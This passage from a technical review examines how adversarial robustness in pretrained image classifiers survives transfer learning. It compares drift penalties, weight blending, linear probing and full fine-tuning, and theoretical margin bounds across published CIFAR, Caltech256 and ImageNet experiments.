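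The penalty comes from Learning without Forgetting, a method for teaching a network a new task without losing an old one. That method keeps the network's class scores close to their old values. Shafahi's group applied the penalty to the features instead, because their earlier experiments had pointed to the features as the source of robustness. Training takes three steps:

1. Run the new task's training images through the robust backbone once and store the features.
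2. Train only the head for 10,000 iterations.
3. Train all the weights for another 10,000 iterations with the penalty, leaving the batch-normalisation parameters fixed.

The paper says only that the second step, called a warm start, improves performance. A likely reason is that a head with random weights would distort the features before it had learned anything. Theorists have since analysed this effect in linear networks.

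The paper does not specify whether the fixed batch-normalisation parameters include the running mean and variance. Whether these were fixed made a large difference when Chen's group transferred a network to house numbers. The paper also gives a learning rate of 0.001 in the main text but a fixed rate of 0.01 in the appendix, and the rate affects how far the weights can move in 10,000 iterations.

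The sweep below covers two transfers, both tested with PGD-20 attacks at 8/255. Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images, such as shifted or mirrored ones.

| Training on the new task | Data augmentation | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10: clean / robust | Half of CIFAR-100 → other half: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, $\lambda_d=10^{-7}$ | No | 89.07% / 0.61% | – |
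| All weights, $\lambda_d=0.001$ | No | 86.15% / 4.70% | 73.30% / 1.92% |
| All weights, $\lambda_d=0.0025$ | No | 81.90% / 15.42% | – |
| All weights, $\lambda_d=0.005$ | No | 79.35% / 17.61% | 66.96% / 10.52% |
| All weights, $\lambda_d=0.01$ | No | 77.73% / 17.55% | 63.32% / 15.68% |
| All weights, $\lambda_d=0.1$ | No | 73.39% / 18.62% | 55.14% / 17.26% |
| Head only, robust backbone | Yes | 72.05% / 17.70% | 58.48% / 15.86% |
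| Head only, standard backbone | Yes | 83.05% / 0.00% | 71.44% / 0.00% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses nearly all its robustness when the penalty is near zero, as it did when Chen's group tried a weak penalty. Most of the robustness recovers as the penalty rises from 0.001 to 0.0025, which more than triples robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points. Beyond 0.005, a stronger penalty mainly lowers clean accuracy.

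At 0.005, the network's clean accuracy is 7 points higher than the frozen backbone's, and its robust accuracy is practically the same. Updating every weight therefore doesn't have to destroy robustness.

The comparison is not quite fair, because only the runs with frozen backbones used data augmentation. Shafahi and colleagues left it out of the other runs because the stored features came from the unaltered images, and they found that these differed too much from the altered images' features to replace them.

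The row with $\lambda_d=0.1$ is probably a better baseline. It also had no augmentation, and its features presumably moved very little, though the paper does not report the drift. Compared with that row, the network at 0.005 gains 6 points of clean accuracy and loses 1 point of robust accuracy, which is still a good trade. The robust-to-clean ratio also falls, from 0.25 to 0.22, so the extra correct answers are mostly ones that an attacker can overturn.

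Augmentation seems to matter more on the split of CIFAR-100. With the strongest penalty, clean accuracy is 3 points below that of the frozen backbone, even though the penalised network has more freedom to fit the task. Overfitting is a plausible cause, since CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class and this network was trained without augmentation.

The split also needs a stronger penalty. At $\lambda_d = 0.005$, robust accuracy is a third lower than with a frozen backbone, whereas at 0.01 it is about the same and clean accuracy is 5 points higher. A value of $\lambda_d$ that works for one task may therefore be too weak for another, and measuring only clean accuracy would miss this.

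All these robust accuracies come from PGD alone. Fan's linear heads on STL-10 lost another 4 to 10 points under AutoAttack, and a drop of that size could reorder the rows with strong penalties. The rows with weak penalties would still have poor robust accuracy, since a stronger attack can only lower it.

### Does the drift cause the loss?

The networks in a sweep differ only in the penalty, so the penalty is what preserved their robustness. This is better evidence than a correlation between drift and robustness across unrelated models would be, but it doesn't show which change in the network reduces robustness.

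The penalty applies only to clean images, whereas robustness depends on what happens to attacked ones. By the triangle inequality, the effect of a perturbation $\delta$ on the fine-tuned features satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}\|z(x+\delta,\theta)-z(x,\theta)\| \le\ & \|z(x+\delta,\theta)-z(x+\delta,\theta_r^*)\| \\ &+ \|z(x+\delta,\theta_r^*)-z(x,\theta_r^*)\| \\ &+ \|z(x,\theta_r^*)-z(x,\theta)\|\end{aligned}$$

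The middle term is the original backbone's sensitivity to the attack, which adversarial training made small. The last term is drift on the clean image, which the penalty limits. The first term is drift on the *attacked* image, which the training doesn't limit directly, so a network could in principle keep its features for every clean image and still become fragile. FARE, a method for making CLIP's encoder robust, limits this drift by controlling the features of attacked images, but it has to generate adversarial examples to do so.

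In the sweep, limiting feature drift on clean images was evidently enough to preserve most of the robustness. One explanation is that the weights started from robust values and moved little under a strong penalty, so features for attacked images would also have stayed near their old values. Measuring drift on both clean and attacked images would test this, but the paper reports neither.

How much robustness survives depends on the task as well as the penalty. When Shafahi's group fine-tuned the robust CIFAR-100 network on its original task, $\lambda_d=0.001$ kept robust accuracy slightly above its starting value, at 24.31%. With the same penalty, fine-tuning that network on CIFAR-10 left only 4.70%. The features already separate the classes of the original task, so changing them during clean training presumably helps less. A result from the original task can therefore make full fine-tuning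 look much safer than it is on a new task.

Penalising drift may not be the best way to gain clean accuracy, either. On the same transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, Chen's group retrained only the last four blocks and got 83.22% clean and 25.23% robust accuracy. No row of the sweep matches both figures. But they used a different robust network, which may have been a better starting point.

The penalty can also hinder fine-tuning when the new training images are adversarial. *TWINS* (2023) tested such a penalty during adversarial fine-tuning of robust backbones. On CIFAR-10 it improved neither clean nor robust accuracy, and on Caltech256 it raised clean accuracy slightly but reduced robustness. The paper suggests that the penalty was too strong and interfered with learning the new task. Training on adversarial examples from the new task can make the network robust there, so keeping the old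 features is less valuable.

### Moving back towards the robust weights

The amount of movement can also be adjusted after training. Zhu and colleagues blend the adversarially trained weights $\theta_{AT}$ with the weights $\theta_{FT}$ they get from clean fine-tuning:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{AT}+\alpha\,\theta_{FT}$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the original network, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the fine-tuned one. When they fine-tuned only the least critical layer of their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a small step away from the robust weights raised clean accuracy and also raised robust accuracy by about 0.3 points. Results varied by up to 0.2 points between training runs, so this is at best weak evidence that clean fine-tuning can improve robustness.

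Zhu's group usually chose an $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.9 to keep robustness within 0.1 points of its starting value, so the network could move most of the way to its fine-tuned weights. They used a learning rate of 0.001 in most cases and note that a larger one can move the weights much further from the robust ones. The same $\alpha$ would then produce a larger change in the weights.

Blending also works on a larger scale. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) started from a ViT-B adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned copies on clean ImageNet images for between a third of an epoch and three epochs. They blended the original and fine-tuned weights and attacked the blended networks with 40 steps of one of AutoAttack's PGD variants at 4/255. Clean and robust accuracy traded off smoothly along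 the line between the two networks, with no sudden collapse in robustness. Robustness may have changed less smoothly during the fine-tuning itself, because training did not follow a straight line between the two sets of weights.

Another experiment by Croce and colleagues shows that robustness depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance. They took networks trained against $L_\infty$ attacks and fine-tuned copies against $L_2$ attacks, then varied the blend of original and copied weights and measured robustness to $L_\infty$ attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best network was 90% original and 10% copy. On ImageNet, the best network came from moving the original weights directly away from the copy's. Both were more robust than the original, so distance from the original weights can't by itself explain a loss of robustness. The copies were adversarially trained throughout,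 and clean fine-tuning may well move the weights in worse directions.

All of these blending experiments kept the original task. The contrast between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 suggests that a network moved to new classes might lose robustness much sooner.

### Robust accuracy during training

Li and colleagues attacked their networks throughout fine-tuning, every 50 steps for the first 700 steps and less often after that, whereas most studies attack only the finished network. They fine-tuned 231 models with seven methods, using five datasets for adversarial attacks and a sixth for changes in image style. These runs produced the Caltech256 curve described earlier, in which robust accuracy peaks early at about 25% and then falls to about 10%.

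The curve shows how sensitivity to very small perturbations changes during fine-tuning, since the budget was only 1/255. The backbone was a *standard* ViT-B, not an adversarially trained one, so the curve doesn't show how fine-tuning reduces robustness gained from adversarial training.

Robust accuracy rose at first because the head started with random weights and got most images wrong even without an attack. It later fell even though clean accuracy kept rising or levelled off at around 90%. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy dropped from at least 0.28 at the peak to about 0.11 by the end, so the network had become more fragile. Li and colleagues think it had begun to use features that predict the new classes well but are easy to attack.

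Feature drift probably explains only part of the decline. Li and colleagues report the same rise and fall for all seven methods, including linear probing, which leaves the features unchanged, so its decline must come from the head. Carletti's experiments on robust backbones also found that a head trained on clean images can rely on fragile combinations of fixed features. Li and colleagues give the size of the fall only for full fine-tuning, bias tuning, LoRA and adapters, so the head's contribution is hard to estimate.

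The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depended on the new task. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed fairly stable while clean accuracy gained its last 2 points. On Caltech256 and the datasets of bird species and dog breeds, robust accuracy fell sharply as clean accuracy gained roughly its last 10 points. Li and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10's classes all appear in the pretraining data, whereas telling bird species apart requires finer detail. Stopping early would therefore preserve more robustness on the harder tasks but lose more clean accuracy.

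Training steps only roughly measure how far the backbone moves. The learning rates listed for Caltech256 differ by a factor of 50 between methods, so 400 steps with one method may change the features far more than 400 steps with another. This makes it harder to interpret the finding that robustness declined more slowly with LoRA and adapters than with full fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues leave adversarially trained backbones to future work, and no published study appears to plot such a backbone's robustness on a new task against training steps, learning rate or distance from the original weights. It is therefore unknown whether most of the robustness disappears in the first few hundred steps or declines gradually over the whole run. Early stopping might preserve robustness as well as a drift penalty does, or it might come too late. Attacking checkpoints from the fine-tuning run with AutoAttack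 and recording feature drift on clean and attacked images would settle much of this.

### Learning rates and resistance to image corruptions

A smaller learning rate is the simplest way to limit movement of the backbone, and Yamada and Otani (2022) varied the learning rate in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*. As their introduction says, they measured resistance to 15 common corruptions, including noise, blur and weather effects such as snow. They did not run adversarial attacks, although people sometimes cite the paper as evidence that adversarial robustness does not survive fine-tuning, partly because one section is headed "Adversarially-trained Networks do not Transfer Robustness to Downstream Tasks".

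Adversarial robustness and robustness to image corruptions can move in opposite directions. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of their robust ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 73.56% to 75.48%, while accuracy under the PGD-10 attack fell by about a point. They took the better results on corrupted images as a sign that fine-tuning had not distorted the robust features, but the drop under PGD-10 is a reason to doubt that.

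Yamada and Otani's main experiments transferred ImageNet backbones to two harder kinds of task, object detection on COCO (a dataset of everyday scenes) and labelling every pixel on ADE20K. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with two trained on altered images to resist corruptions, using the methods ANT and DeepAug+. They also included Swin-T, a small vision transformer with no special training for robustness. The table gives the share of performance that each *frozen* backbone lost to corruption, first on COCO and then on ADE20K. "Digital" covers effects such as compression.

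| Frozen backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 36.09% / 48.98% | 44.00% / 29.42% | 21.17% / 17.01% | 17.59% / 25.68% |
| ResNet-50 with ANT | 21.90% / 17.78% | 39.25% / 23.41% | 17.70% / 12.99% | 16.22% / 25.62% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAug+ | 16.39% / 20.07% | 29.25% / 19.47% | 15.49% / 13.01% | 11.27% / 19.12% |
| Swin-T | 18.01% / 13.57% | 38.18% / 23.50% | 17.90% / 16.42% | 10.12% / 14.28% |

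Both specially trained ResNets lost less than the standard one in every column, so some of their resistance carried over. After full fine-tuning, they kept an advantage over the standard ResNet on COCO and ADE20K, but Swin-T lost the least. Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can erase robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from the architecture. On CIFAR-10, however, the standard ResNet-50 was the most resistant after full fine-tuning.

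In the section with the misleading heading, Yamada and Otani test four of Salman's ResNet-50s, adversarially trained with $L_2$ budgets from 0.1 to 5. The network with the smallest budget lost the smallest share of its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, but the largest share of its performance after full fine-tuning on COCO and ADE20K. Yamada and Otani conclude from this that adversarial training does not help robustness transfer. But the networks trained with larger budgets lost less of their performance on the new tasks, so the result hardly shows that adversarial training was useless there. The experiment also doesn't include frozen versions of these backbones, so it can't measure how much resistance fine-tuning removed.

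In their learning-rate sweep, Yamada and Otani fine-tuned a backbone pretrained with PRIME, another method based on altered images, at three learning rates, using the same amount of computation for each. Smaller rates gave lower clean performance but also a smaller percentage loss under corruption. Yamada and Otani regard this as partial evidence that small updates preserve robustness. The description of the plot suggests that they also used PRIME during fine-tuning, in which case the fine-tuning was not clean.

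Even for corruption, the result doesn't show that a smaller learning rate gives a better model, because the networks trained at smaller rates on COCO also performed worse on corrupted images in absolute terms. A percentage loss can shrink just because the clean score is lower. In another of the paper's experiments, using PRIME during fine-tuning on COCO cut the percentage loss from 22.29% to 21.21%, but the detection score on corrupted images fell from 28.30 to 24.80. A learning-rate sweep on an adversarially trained backbone would have the same problem.

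## Separating inherited robustness from robustness learned on the new task

Robust transfer methods often start from a robust backbone and then train on adversarial examples from the new task. The resulting network may have inherited some of its robustness and learned the rest, but its final score doesn't show how much came from each. Comparing it with a network trained from the same backbone on only clean images gives an estimate of the split.

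### Subtracting the clean-trained score

Hua and colleagues ran each of their six methods twice from the same robust backbone, once on clean images and once on adversarial images at 8/255. They count robust accuracy after clean fine-tuning as inherited, because clean training should add no robustness of its own, and treat the rest as learned:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \underbrace{R_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{adv}} - R_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{learned}}$$

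With prompt tuning (VPT) on Caltech256, for example, the Swin's robust accuracy was 11.50% after clean fine-tuning and 53.07% after adversarial fine-tuning. The 41.57-point difference is the part learned on the new task, and it makes up 78% of the final accuracy. Each cell below gives robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning, under ten-step PGD at 8/255, followed by the share learned on the new task.

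| Method | Swin, Caltech256 | ViT, Caltech256 | Swin, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 49.13% / 99.7% | 36.68% / 82.5% | 59.12% / 98.4% | 51.62% / 81.5% |
| Adapters | 52.73% / 92.6% | 46.51% / 79.3% | 55.70% / 92.4% | 52.63% / 84.5% |
| LoRA | 50.25% / 97.0% | 45.16% / 85.6% | 56.88% / 76.2% | 56.28% / 61.7% |
| Bias tuning | 52.43% / 98.5% | 47.19% / 91.3% | 56.94% / 87.6% | 52.94% / 82.3% |
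| VPT | 53.07% / 78.3% | 46.79% / 80.9% | 57.38% / 74.5% | 54.25% / 81.2% |
| Linear probing | 54.47% / 13.5% | 48.22% / 32.1% | 37.30% / 41.3% | 35.81% / 44.5% |

Linear probing has the smallest learned share in every column. The paper highlights the contrast between 99% for full fine-tuning and 13% for linear probing, which comes from the Swin on Caltech256 and is the most extreme of the four.

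A small learned share can also mean that the method couldn't learn much robustness on the new task. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training added about 15 points to linear probing and 35 to 58 points to the other methods, so linear probing ended up far less robust than the others.

The shares might change under a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the adversarially trained Swin probe's score from 37.30% to 26.6%, but lowered full fine-tuning's only from 59.12% to 54.9%. If the clean-trained probe is even more sensitive to the choice of attack, it inherited less robustness than we would estimate from PGD.

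The subtraction is easiest to interpret for linear probing because both probes use the same features, so any difference between them comes from the head. With full fine-tuning, the two runs end with different backbones. Clean training may destroy inherited robustness that adversarial training preserves, and the subtraction then counts that robustness as learned. The 99% is therefore probably too high.

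A third run helps separate the effect of the head from that of the backbone. *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (2023) evaluates each pretrained backbone with a clean-trained head, an adversarially trained head and adversarial full fine-tuning. In the same order, the Swin results on CIFAR-10 are 21.91%, 37.30% and 59.12%, so changing the backbone helped more than changing the head. On Caltech256, they are 47.10%, 54.47% and 49.13%, so unfreezing the backbone lowered robustness by 5 points, even though the training images were adversarial.

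How much robustness an adversarially trained head adds also depends on the backbone. On CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues found that such a head added only a little robustness to AdvCL, their contrastive method, but a lot to the methods they compared it with. AdvCL with a clean-trained head still beat all of those methods with adversarially trained heads. They take this as a sign that AdvCL's features are more robust. However, they used only PGD attacks in this comparison, and PGD had overstated AdvCL's lead in their main results.

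### Starting from a standard backbone instead

Another way to estimate inheritance is to keep the adversarial fine-tuning and replace the robust backbone with a standard one, which Hua and colleagues also did. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning of the Swin reached 34.77% from a standard backbone and 49.13% from the robust one. By this measure, robust pretraining accounts for 29% of the final score, compared with less than 1% under the subtraction. The share is 99% for the linear probe, which had almost no robustness on a standard backbone.

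The 29% isn't purely inherited robustness either. The network that started from the standard backbone also learned the task less well, reaching 62.71% clean accuracy compared with 77.35% from the robust backbone. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning from a standard backbone often transfers poorly, even at small perturbation budgets, and that the network starts adapting to the new task only in later epochs. A robust backbone may therefore help partly by making adversarial training easier.

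The robust backbone's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, at 7 points for the Swin and 1 point for the ViT. With enough data, adversarial full fine-tuning can apparently give a standard backbone most of the robustness it lacks.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* makes the comparison on a larger scale, using six small datasets. It pairs 40 backbones with two adversarial losses, giving 80 combinations for each fine-tuning method, ten of them with a robust backbone. All training used a perturbation budget of 4/255. The main ranking uses a Borda score, which gives a combination points for every other combination it beats on each dataset under each of five conditions: clean images, common corruptions and AutoAttack under three distances.

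Robust backbones took the first eight places with linear probing and the first four after five epochs of full fine-tuning. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth. One would expect this pattern if robust pretraining matters most when the network has little opportunity to learn robustness on the new task.

The linear-probing ranking is a poor measure of how much robustness the probes inherited. A standard EfficientNet ranked tenth even though its accuracy averaged 1.8% across all the datasets and conditions, which is what random guessing would score. This is presumably because many other standard backbones did worse than guessing under attack.

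Adding up the accuracies gives a better idea of absolute performance. Out of a maximum of 30, the best linear probe scored 9.13 and the best fully fine-tuned network scored 19.79. All five robust backbones scored higher with full fine-tuning than with linear probing, whichever loss they used. These totals include accuracy on clean and corrupted images, so they don't measure adversarial robustness alone.

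The full fine-tuning ranking isn't a fair test of robust pretraining, because some of the standard backbones were pretrained on far more images. A fairer comparison pairs each robust backbone with a standard one of the same architecture, also pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet. There are ten such pairs across the two losses, and after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning the robust version had the higher total in five of them. This is a much weaker advantage than Hua and colleagues found, perhaps because the benchmark tuned separate learning rates for the backbone and the head.

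### Attacking beyond the pretraining budget

Hua and colleagues also tested their explanation by changing the attack budget. If a linear probe gets its robustness mainly from pretraining, which used only 4/255, attacks at 8/255 should hurt it more than they hurt methods that learn most of their robustness on the new task. They adversarially fine-tuned the Swin on Stanford Dogs at 8/255 and ran AutoAttack at both budgets.

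| Method | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Share kept at the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 42.5% | 20.1% | 47% |
| Adapters | 68.5% | 36.3% | 53% |
| LoRA | 63.3% | 32.4% | 51% |
| Bias tuning | 67.3% | 35.9% | 53% |
| VPT | 67.3% | 34.4% | 51% |
| Linear probing | 73.5% | 30.9% | 42% |

The probe drops from first place to fifth and loses the largest share of its robust accuracy, as the explanation predicts. But every method loses about half, and the probe's loss of 58% is only slightly more than full fine-tuning's 53%. At 8/255 the probe is still almost 11 points ahead of full fine-tuning. It also classifies nearly a third of the images correctly under attack at twice the pretraining budget, so its robustness extends beyond that budget.

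Full fine-tuning is a poor comparison on Stanford Dogs because it learned the task badly, reaching 65.85% clean accuracy compared with 91.55% for the probe. The dataset's photographs come from ImageNet, so the backbone's original features already suited it unusually well. Adapters are a more informative comparison, with 87.98% clean accuracy. The probe's robust accuracy was 5 points higher than theirs at 4/255 and 5 points lower at 8/255.

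*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* provides a partial check, using a Swin pretrained at the same budget. It reports results for separate networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255, each attacked at its own budget. On Stanford Dogs, the linear probe's robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 52.8% at 4/255 to 26.3% at 8/255. The probe trailed bias tuning and adapters at both budgets, so the change in ranking did not recur. On Flowers, linear probing and full fine-tuning both kept about 67% of their robust accuracy at 8/255. These results give little support to the idea that a probe is especially sensitive to budgets above 4/255, though differences of a few points are uncertain because only 1,000 test images were used per dataset.

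The same study covers a wider range of budgets on Caltech256, again matching the training budget to the attack. These are its results under ten-step PGD:

| Budget | Full fine-tuning: clean / robust | Linear probing: clean / robust | Probe's lead in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 82.95% / 72.21% | 87.14% / 80.17% | 8.0 points |
| 4/255 | 81.12% / 64.52% | 86.80% / 71.41% | 6.9 points |
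| 8/255 | 76.33% / 50.42% | 85.76% / 53.43% | 3.0 points |
| 16/255 | 66.38% / 34.45% | 78.85% / 31.07% | −3.4 points |
| 24/255 | 2.94% / 2.94% | 80.41% / 17.84% | 14.9 points |

The probe's lead shrinks as the budget grows, with no sudden drop just above 4/255, and disappears somewhere between 8/255 and 16/255. At 24/255, full fine-tuning failed to train, so we can't infer anything about inherited robustness from the probe's large lead there.

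Both studies fit a weaker version of the budget explanation. A head can only use features that pretraining made robust to small perturbations, and these features become less reliable as perturbations grow. Methods that change the features can adapt them to larger budgets, at least until training becomes unstable.

### Predicting when a linear probe will do well

The probe did well on Caltech256 and badly on CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues suspected that clean accuracy could predict this, because a linear head can make use of robust features only if they suit the new task. They compared linear probing (LP) with full fine-tuning (FT) using two relative differences:

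$$a=\frac{\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{LP}_{\text{clean}})-\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{FT}_{\text{clean}})}{\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{FT}_{\text{clean}})},\qquad r=\frac{\mathrm{rob}(\mathrm{LP}_{\text{adv}})-\mathrm{rob}(\mathrm{FT}_{\text{adv}})}{\mathrm{rob}(\mathrm{FT}_{\text{adv}})}$$

Here $a$ compares the linear probe's clean accuracy with that of full fine-tuning after clean training, and $r$ compares their robust accuracy after adversarial training. For the Swin on Caltech256, $a$ is −3% and $r$ is +11%, so the probe fitted the task nearly as well as full fine-tuning and was more robust. On CIFAR-10, $a$ is −8% and $r$ is −37%.

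Across 51 models and five datasets, the correlation between $a$ and $r$ was 0.896. The probe was generally the more robust option when $a$ was near or above zero.

There is less evidence for this correlation than you would expect from the number of models. Hua and colleagues paired every full fine-tuning run on a dataset with every linear-probing run on it, so on CIFAR-10 five settings for one method and six for the other produced 30 points, which are not independent because they share models. Most of the variation that matters is between datasets, and there are only five.

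Overfitting might explain part of the pattern, because adversarial full fine-tuning can do badly on a small dataset, which raises $r$ even if the probe is no better. But dataset size can't be the whole explanation. On CUB200, a bird dataset with only about 30 training images per class, full fine-tuning still scored higher than the probe (31.55% versus 24.56%).

For a new task, the correlation suggests running both methods on clean images first. If the probe's clean accuracy is within a few percent of full fine-tuning's, adversarial linear probing is likely to be at least as robust as adversarial full fine-tuning. If the probe trails by 8% or more, full fine-tuning is probably better. The test is fairly quick. In the timings from *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, the two clean runs on Caltech256 took about 3 hours in total, and the two adversarial runs took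 about 25.

The prediction is only about which of the two methods will perform better, not how robust either network will be or how much robustness a probe will keep after clean training.

### Starting full fine-tuning from a trained head

If full fine-tuning loses inherited robustness because a random head distorts the features early in training, starting with a trained head should preserve more of that robustness. Hua and colleagues' method, robust linear initialization, adversarially trains a linear head on the frozen backbone, then adversarially fine-tunes the whole network. All the scores below are for the Swin under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

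| New task | Linear probe alone | Full fine-tuning, random head | Full fine-tuning, robust head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.30% | 59.12% | 60.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.46% | 35.62% | 37.38% |
| CUB200 | 24.56% | 31.55% | 32.03% |
| Caltech256 | 54.47% | 49.13% | 55.42% |
| Stanford Dogs | 45.45% | 24.79% | 45.57% |

The robust head helps most on Caltech256 and Stanford Dogs, where the probe already beats ordinary full fine-tuning. On those datasets the final network is hardly more robust than the probe it started from, and on Stanford Dogs the two have the same clean accuracy and AutoAttack scores at both budgets. Full fine-tuning evidently added almost nothing there, so the method worked by preserving the probe's accuracy and robustness.

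The trained head may not account for all of the improvement. The search over learning rates included smaller values for networks with a trained head, and the rates selected for full fine-tuning were five to ten times lower than with a random head. A lower rate would also limit how far the features move. The head can help even if it isn't robust. On Caltech256, a head trained on clean images raised the final score from 49.13% to 52.85%, more than half of the improvement from the robust head.

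*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* repeated the experiment on Stanford Dogs at two budgets. At 8/255, full fine-tuning from a robust head scored 36.56%, about 2 points more than the probe alone. At 4/255, it scored 64.64%, about 4 points less. Further adversarial training therefore raised the score at the budget beyond the one used in pretraining and lowered it at the budget within it, but one dataset can't establish a pattern.

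In all these experiments, full fine-tuning used adversarial images, so the training itself optimized for robustness. A trained head protects robustness much less when the fine-tuning images are clean. Shafahi's networks also had a trained head, but the run with the weakest drift penalty still lost nearly all its robustness.

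## Mathematical explanations of what is kept and what is lost

Linear probing often keeps more robustness than full fine-tuning. A short calculation helps explain why by showing what must stay small for an attack not to change a linear head's prediction.

### The margin argument

Suppose a linear head with class weights $w_i$ correctly assigns an image with features $z$ to class $y$. Its clean margin over another class $j$ is

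$$m_j=(w_y-w_j)^\top z$$

As in the earlier comparison of attacks on frozen encoders, moving the features by $\Delta z$ changes this margin by $(w_y-w_j)^\top\Delta z$. The change is at most $\|w_y-w_j\|\,\|\Delta z\|$ in size. The prediction therefore cannot flip to class $j$ if

$$\|w_y-w_j\|_2\cdot\max\|\Delta z\|_2<m_j$$

Suppose the margin is 1.5 and the norm of the weight difference is 2. If no attack within the budget can move the features by more than 0.5, the margin falls by at most 1.0 and the prediction is safe. If fine-tuning makes the backbone more sensitive, so that an attack can move the features by 1.2, the margin could fall by 2.4 and the prediction is no longer guaranteed. It may still hold, because the features might not move in a direction that lowers the margin much.

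Freezing the backbone, including its batch-normalisation statistics, keeps the largest possible movement for this image at 0.5, but the margin and the norm depend on the head and can still change. A new head with a margin of 0.8 and the same norm guarantees the answer only up to a movement of 0.4, less than the possible 0.5. A network can therefore lose robustness when only its classifier is retrained, as Carletti and colleagues found on the original task. A new dataset adds a second risk, because the frozen features may move further on unfamiliar images.

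Multiplying all the head's weights by ten multiplies both sides of the inequality by ten, so an overconfident head is no safer.

### A criterion and a bound for linear heads

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, turned this argument into two theorems. One is a criterion for robust classification, which applies the calculation to every competing class at once. With $z(x)$ for the features of image $x$ and $f_i(x)$ for the score of class $i$, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction if

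$$\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2<\min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2}$$

The other theorem limits how much an attack can raise the average loss. With probability at least $1-\rho$ over a sample of $n$ images,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}-\mathcal{L}\le L(W)\,C_1\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|z(x_i+\delta)-z(x_i)\|_2+C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

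$C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and $C_2$ is the largest value the loss can take. $L(W)$ measures the size of the head's weights. For cross-entropy, $C_1$ is 2 and $L(W)$ is the length of the longest class weight vector. The last term accounts for sampling error.

Nern and colleagues call the average feature movement the *adversarial sensitivity score*. Adversarial training reduces it. In an experiment on drawings of simple shapes, the score was 2.29 for an adversarially trained network and 23.80 for a standard one.

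Both theorems assume a linear head but nothing about how the backbone was trained. The loss bound also requires a bounded loss, independently drawn images and a network fixed before the images are drawn, so the training images can't be used.

To test the theorems, Nern's group trained linear heads on two adversarially trained Wide-ResNets, one trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene). The group used PGD-20 at 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone but only 1/255 for the ImageNet one.

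| Backbone → new task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet → Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

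Every image that met the criterion withstood the attack, but so did many that didn't meet it. The criterion assumes that the features move in the worst direction for the head, which they often don't. The loss bound is loose for the same reason. For the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, it allows the loss to rise by about 8.6, but the loss actually rose by 0.74.

Meeting the criterion in this experiment is also not a proof, because Nern and colleagues estimated the largest feature movement with PGD, which may miss it. A guarantee would need an upper bound on the movement.

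They also use the loss bound to argue for penalising large weights in the head. On the same transfer, such a penalty cut the length of the longest weight vector from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46. The classifier did not necessarily become more robust, because shrinking every weight by the same factor can reduce the rise in loss without changing any predictions. Relative to the length of the longest weight vector, the rise in loss grew, and the paper gives no robust accuracy for these heads.

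### Predicting robustness before training a head

The sensitivity score needs no labels, so a user can compute it before training anything. Nern and colleagues suggest comparing the score on the pretraining images with the score on the new task's images. For the CIFAR-100 backbone, the score was 1.0 on CIFAR-100, 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 1.05 on Intel Image, and robustness transferred to both new tasks. For the ImageNet backbone, the score was 1.27 on ImageNet and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, where no robustness was left.

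The score is less informative between these extremes. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images to 128 pixels instead of 256 raised the ImageNet backbone's robust accuracy from 16% to 57%, yet the score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7. Much of the lost robustness evidently comes from the enlargement itself, since at 256 pixels each original pixel becomes 64 that the attacker can change separately. Nern's group, however, attribute the high scores to the difference between the two datasets.

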